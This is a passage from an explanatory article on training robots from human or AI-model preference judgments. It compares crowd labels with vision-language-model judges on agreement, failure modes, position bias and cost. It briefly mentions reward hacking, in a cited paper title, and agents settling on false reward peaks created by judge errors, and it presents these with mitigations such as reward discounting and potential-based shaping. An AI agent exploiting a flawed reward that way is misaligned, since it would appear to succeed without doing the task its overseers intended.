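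A platform can't put Bradley–Terry scores directly into such a table, because a large difference between two scores shows that a group chooses consistently, not that it cares a lot. To compare how much groups care, the platform would have to ask them another question, such as how much of a problem each route would be.

Other methods fall in between. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward wherever annotators disagree, which steers the agent away from contested behaviour. This is sensible for a robot near people, but it could make the agent avoid something that a minority badly needs. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* looks for safety standards that people share even when they want different things, and applies them to new tasks. For example, a household robot could use everyone's feedback to learn not to bump into people,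 and its own household's feedback to learn where to park.

To keep these options open, a project should store an anonymous trainer number with every answer, which takes almost no effort. Chhan and colleagues note that public sets of human preferences usually lack such numbers, which makes it much harder to find out later who disagreed with whom.

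## Can AI models take the crowd's place?

AI models can already take the crowd's place on many questions with a visible answer, such as which of two pictures shows a drawer further open. They do worse when the difference is small, when success depends on contact, or when the objects look unusual. A single model also tends to repeat its mistakes. Models can't substitute for asking the people around a robot what they want.

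### How a model answers the crowd's questions

A vision-language model reads images and text together, so it can work from the same material as a kitchen volunteer: a description of the goal and two pictures. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, trained simulated robots this way:

1. The program draws two pictures at random from the agent's stored attempts.
2. The model describes both and compares how well each one meets the goal.
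3. A second prompt turns that description into an answer: the first picture, the second, or no clear difference. The program discards answers of the last kind.
4. The remaining answers train a reward model through the Bradley–Terry formula, and the agent learns from the predicted reward.

For each new task, a person only has to write a sentence describing the goal. The same answers could also train HuGE's goal selector, which would use them only to steer exploration.

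On every task except folding a cloth, six of the seven, the agent did at least as well as one whose answers came from the simulator's own reward. Asking the AI model for a score between 0 and 1 worked worse on every task. On the drawer task, most scores were 0, so the reward model probably learned to predict 0 everywhere. On three tasks, the software made the robot invisible to focus the AI model on the object, but this also hid whether the gripper had a good hold.

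### Methods that have replaced it

*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of this design. The model often gives no answer when two pictures look alike, and an untrained agent produces little worth comparing. SPEAR learns to predict the probability that the model will answer, then multiplies it by how informative the answer would be. The agent starts with a rough reward that the model writes as code, and switches to the learned reward when it stops improving. SPEAR averaged 88.9% success on six simulated tasks, compared with 65.1% for RL-VLM-F using the same open model, InternVL3-78B.

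The method also trained a real robot arm to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball, using 500 to 720 comparisons per task from a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. At the kitchen volunteers' speed, a person would have needed about 48 minutes to make the 720 comparisons for the drawer. But someone still had to put the drawer back after each of about 364 attempts over some five and a half hours, which took more human time than the model saved.

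Another approach is to build a specialised judge. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, plus videos of people. The judge estimates progress frame by frame and can compare two recordings. Software made the training comparisons by pairing successes with failures, pairing the right task with a wrong one, and playing part of a video backwards so that the robot seemed to undo its work.

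A real arm trained with this judge's scores went from a 20% success rate to 85% in at most 45 minutes, with people only resetting the scene. The arm reached 55% with scores from an earlier judge, *RoboReward* (2026), partly because that judge often gave full marks for picking up the wrong object. People still did much of the underlying work, since about four fifths of the recordings came from datasets of expert demonstrations.

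Other methods change what the model supplies. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on a model's comparisons. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) returns to rating one attempt at a time and reports that ratings are more efficient than comparisons. The poor scores in RL-VLM-F may therefore not apply to every rating method. *TOPReward* (2026) uses the probability that a model assigns to the word "true" when asked whether the robot has completed the task. In Liang and colleagues' tests, it ranked failed, partial and successful attempts poorly, scoring 0.13 on a scale where 0 means no relation to the correct order and 1 means a perfect match. The specialised judge scored 0.64.

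### How often models agree with people

Three studies compared models with people directly. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) asked ten people who knew the racing game to choose between pairs of AI drivers. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) had three people compare 200 pairs of robot videos to rank finished policies. *R^3* (2026) tested newer models on a robot model's written responses, which are probably easier to judge than its movements.

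| Study and material | Models | Agreement with people | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, video only | GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 78.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, video and driving data | GPT-4.1 | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| Wang, Ruan and colleagues, standard simulated tasks | Eight versions of Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and Gemma 3 | 78–87% | Not reported |
| Wang, Ruan and colleagues, simulated copies of real tasks | The same eight | 88.5–93% | Not reported |
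| *R^3*, written responses | Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90%, 91%, 93% | 94.7% |

In the racing game, GPT-4.1 came close to the practical limit set by how often people disagreed with each other, but only when it also received the driving data, while people had only the videos. A robot platform could similarly give the model joint positions and grip readings alongside the pictures. The 94.7% for written responses slightly overstates how well people did, because each person's vote counted toward the majority it was compared with. That comparison covered only 100 responses, so the differences between the three models could be due to chance.

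Newer or larger models don't always judge robots better. *RoboReward* had 22 models score recordings from 1 to 5. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 points on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.90. A specialised model with only 8 billion parameters had the smallest error, 0.67, but it wasn't best on every part of the test.

The input a model receives also matters. When Liang and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini only the last frame of each recording, it picked the better attempt 55.5% of the time, barely above chance. Their own judge, which received frames from the whole recording, was right 82.5% of the time.

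Agreement doesn't prove that a model's answers would train an agent as well as a crowd's, and no published study seems to have trained the same agent with each. *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (2026) comes closest. It tested an agent that asks questions while searching for an object, and found similar success whether a person or a model answered. However, those answers helped the agent during a search and weren't used to train it.

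### Where the models fail

Like people, models do worst on pictures that look alike. Wu and colleagues gave five open models pairs of frames from the same successful recording. The further apart the frames were, the more often the models answered and the more often they were right.

| Frames apart | No answer | Correct when the models answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 76% | 62% |
| 6–10 | 71% | 85% |
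| 11–20 | 67% | 97% |
| 21–30 | 48% | 99% |
| More than 30 | 28% | 99.7% |

The last two rows cover fewer tasks, and an agent in training gets into stranger positions than those in a clean demonstration. It is still useful that the models mostly gave no answer on the pairs that would have been hardest for them. *PRIMT* (2025) found the same link between visible differences and accuracy using labels from human experts. It also found that language models were more accurate when two attempts differed more in how they unfolded.

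Contact is hard to assess because a gripper touching a handle can look just like one holding it. Soft objects are also difficult. When Liang and colleagues tested how well their judge detected failed attempts, it scored 0.94 out of 1 for moving a banana but 0.58 for folding a towel. GPT-5 mini scored 0.48 for the banana and 0.27 for the towel.

Models can do no better than guessing on unfamiliar objects. Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested two small models in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. One was right about 75% of the time on a microwave. The other was right only 48% of the time on a bright green drawer and on a black door with an odd handle. A single fixed camera adds to the problem because the picture may not show what the model needs to answer correctly.

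Models also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. In *VISOR* (2026), GPT's positive verdicts on a picking-up task were right 78% of the time, but it found only 54% of the true cases. Gemini found 84% of them, but its positive verdicts were right only 61% of the time. A project should choose its judge according to whether false positives or missed cases would do more harm.

### Why one model can't act as a crowd

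Asking the same model 15 times is very different from asking 15 people, because the model has the same training and sees the same picture each time. Whatever misled it once will probably mislead it again. As with the crowd's answers in CrowdMAPS, the more strongly the answers are correlated, the less information each extra one adds.

If people's answers had a correlation of 0.1 and repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.9, 15 people would be worth about six independent votes, and 15 answers from the model would be worth about 1.1. These correlations are made up, and no study seems to have measured them for robot pictures. Using several models should help, but they may share training data or be built on the same base model.

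A bias towards one position is a clear example of a repeated mistake. Müller and Kudenko showed a small model, Ovis2, every pair of pictures in both orders. On four tasks, it chose the second picture at least 80% of the time. Based on their counts, it chose the same picture in both orders for at most 39% of pairs on a button-pressing task and at most 13% on a window-opening task. The eight models in *R2S-Eval* did much better, keeping their choice in 91.5% of cases.

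Swapping the order exposes this bias, and randomising it lets the bias cancel out over many pairs. Neither helps if a model misclassifies a closed drawer as open, because it will make the same mistake in both positions. Such errors can create the false peaks where an agent gets stuck.

Müller and Kudenko reduce the damage with potential-based reward shaping. The agent keeps a true reward of 1 for success, and the model's answers only add this bonus:

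bonus = γ × (score of the next state) − (score of the current state)

Here γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. If the model wrongly gives an alcove a score of 0.7, the agent gains about 0.7 by entering and loses it by leaving. It gains nothing by staying, whereas an ordinary learned reward would add to its total at every step. In a test where a program answered every question wrongly, the agent still learned to open a door. But the method needs a reliable signal of success, such as a sensor on the door.

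### What an answer costs

Models aren't always faster or cheaper than people. In Wu and colleagues' drawer test, the model took about 30 seconds per question, while a kitchen volunteer took four. Because some questions went unanswered and were discarded, their system needed about 48 seconds per usable answer, and RL-VLM-F needed 67.

They ran their experiments on eight graphics processors. At $0.92 an hour each, the rate that Agarwal and colleagues assumed for COBALT, a usable answer would cost about 10 cents with the new system and 14 cents with RL-VLM-F. GEAR's human labels cost about 7.4 cents each. The 10-cent and 14-cent estimates assume that all eight processors were busy throughout, and $0.92 is probably too low for such powerful processors.

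Smaller or hosted models can be much faster. *Benchmarking Interaction* reports response times of as little as 2 seconds for a model and 4 to 15 seconds for a person. An answer that took 5 seconds on one processor priced at $0.92 an hour would cost about a tenth of a cent. Models can also answer many questions at once and work through the night. A project that pays a crowd may already be paying human rates for some answers that come from AI.

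### Sending people only the hard questions

A mixed system lets a fast model answer most questions and saves a better judge for the uncertain ones. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model that measures how well pictures match a written goal. It answers in under 0.009 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

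The program checks each answer against the reward model's prediction. If they roughly agree, it keeps the answer. If the reward model gave that answer less than a 1 in 1,000 chance, the program reverses it. It treats the pairs in between as uncertain and sends up to 32 of them from each round of 128 new pairs to the better judge. It also uses that judge's answers to retrain the small model.

This matched PEBBLE's performance with 50% to 80% fewer labels from the better judge. Reusing the small model on a related task, such as opening a window after learning to close one, increased the reduction to 75% to 90%. In the best case, 2,500 labels replaced 25,000. At four seconds per label, that would cut a crowd's work from 28 hours to under three, and at GEAR's price, the bill from $1,850 to $185.

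However, no people took part. The better judge was a program in the main tests and Gemini in the others, where the saving was 50%. People make more mistakes on hard pairs, so they might need to answer more of them. Also, if the small model and the reward model both fail to detect a wall, they will agree and nobody will check the answer. A platform should therefore also send people a random sample of the confident answers.

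### What is left for people to do

For tasks such as opening a drawer, there is a good case that people are now needed mainly to check the AI model's judgments. If the model agrees with people about 90% of the time, 400 pairs are enough to measure its agreement rate to within three percentage points. With three people judging each pair at GEAR's price, this would cost about $90. Each new kind of task needs its own check, because a model that judges microwave tasks well may misjudge attempts to open an unfamiliar door.

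The case for asking people what they want is stronger when the goal is vague. Ma and colleagues told their system to win races while "maintaining good sportsmanship". In both versions of the experiment, GPT-4.1 compared the drivers. In one, a researcher also commented on the best driver after each of four rounds, and all ten final drivers stayed within the limits on collisions and leaving the track. In the other, a language model wrote the comments, and only three of ten did. The few comments from one person made a difference that is unlikely to be chance, though a newer model might do better than the one tested.

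A model can also learn from its training data what most people tend to like, but only the people around the robot can say what they need, as with the parking question. High agreement rates can hide this problem. Both *R2S-Eval* and *R^3* compared models with the majority view among three people, so a model could score well without ever agreeing with the minority.
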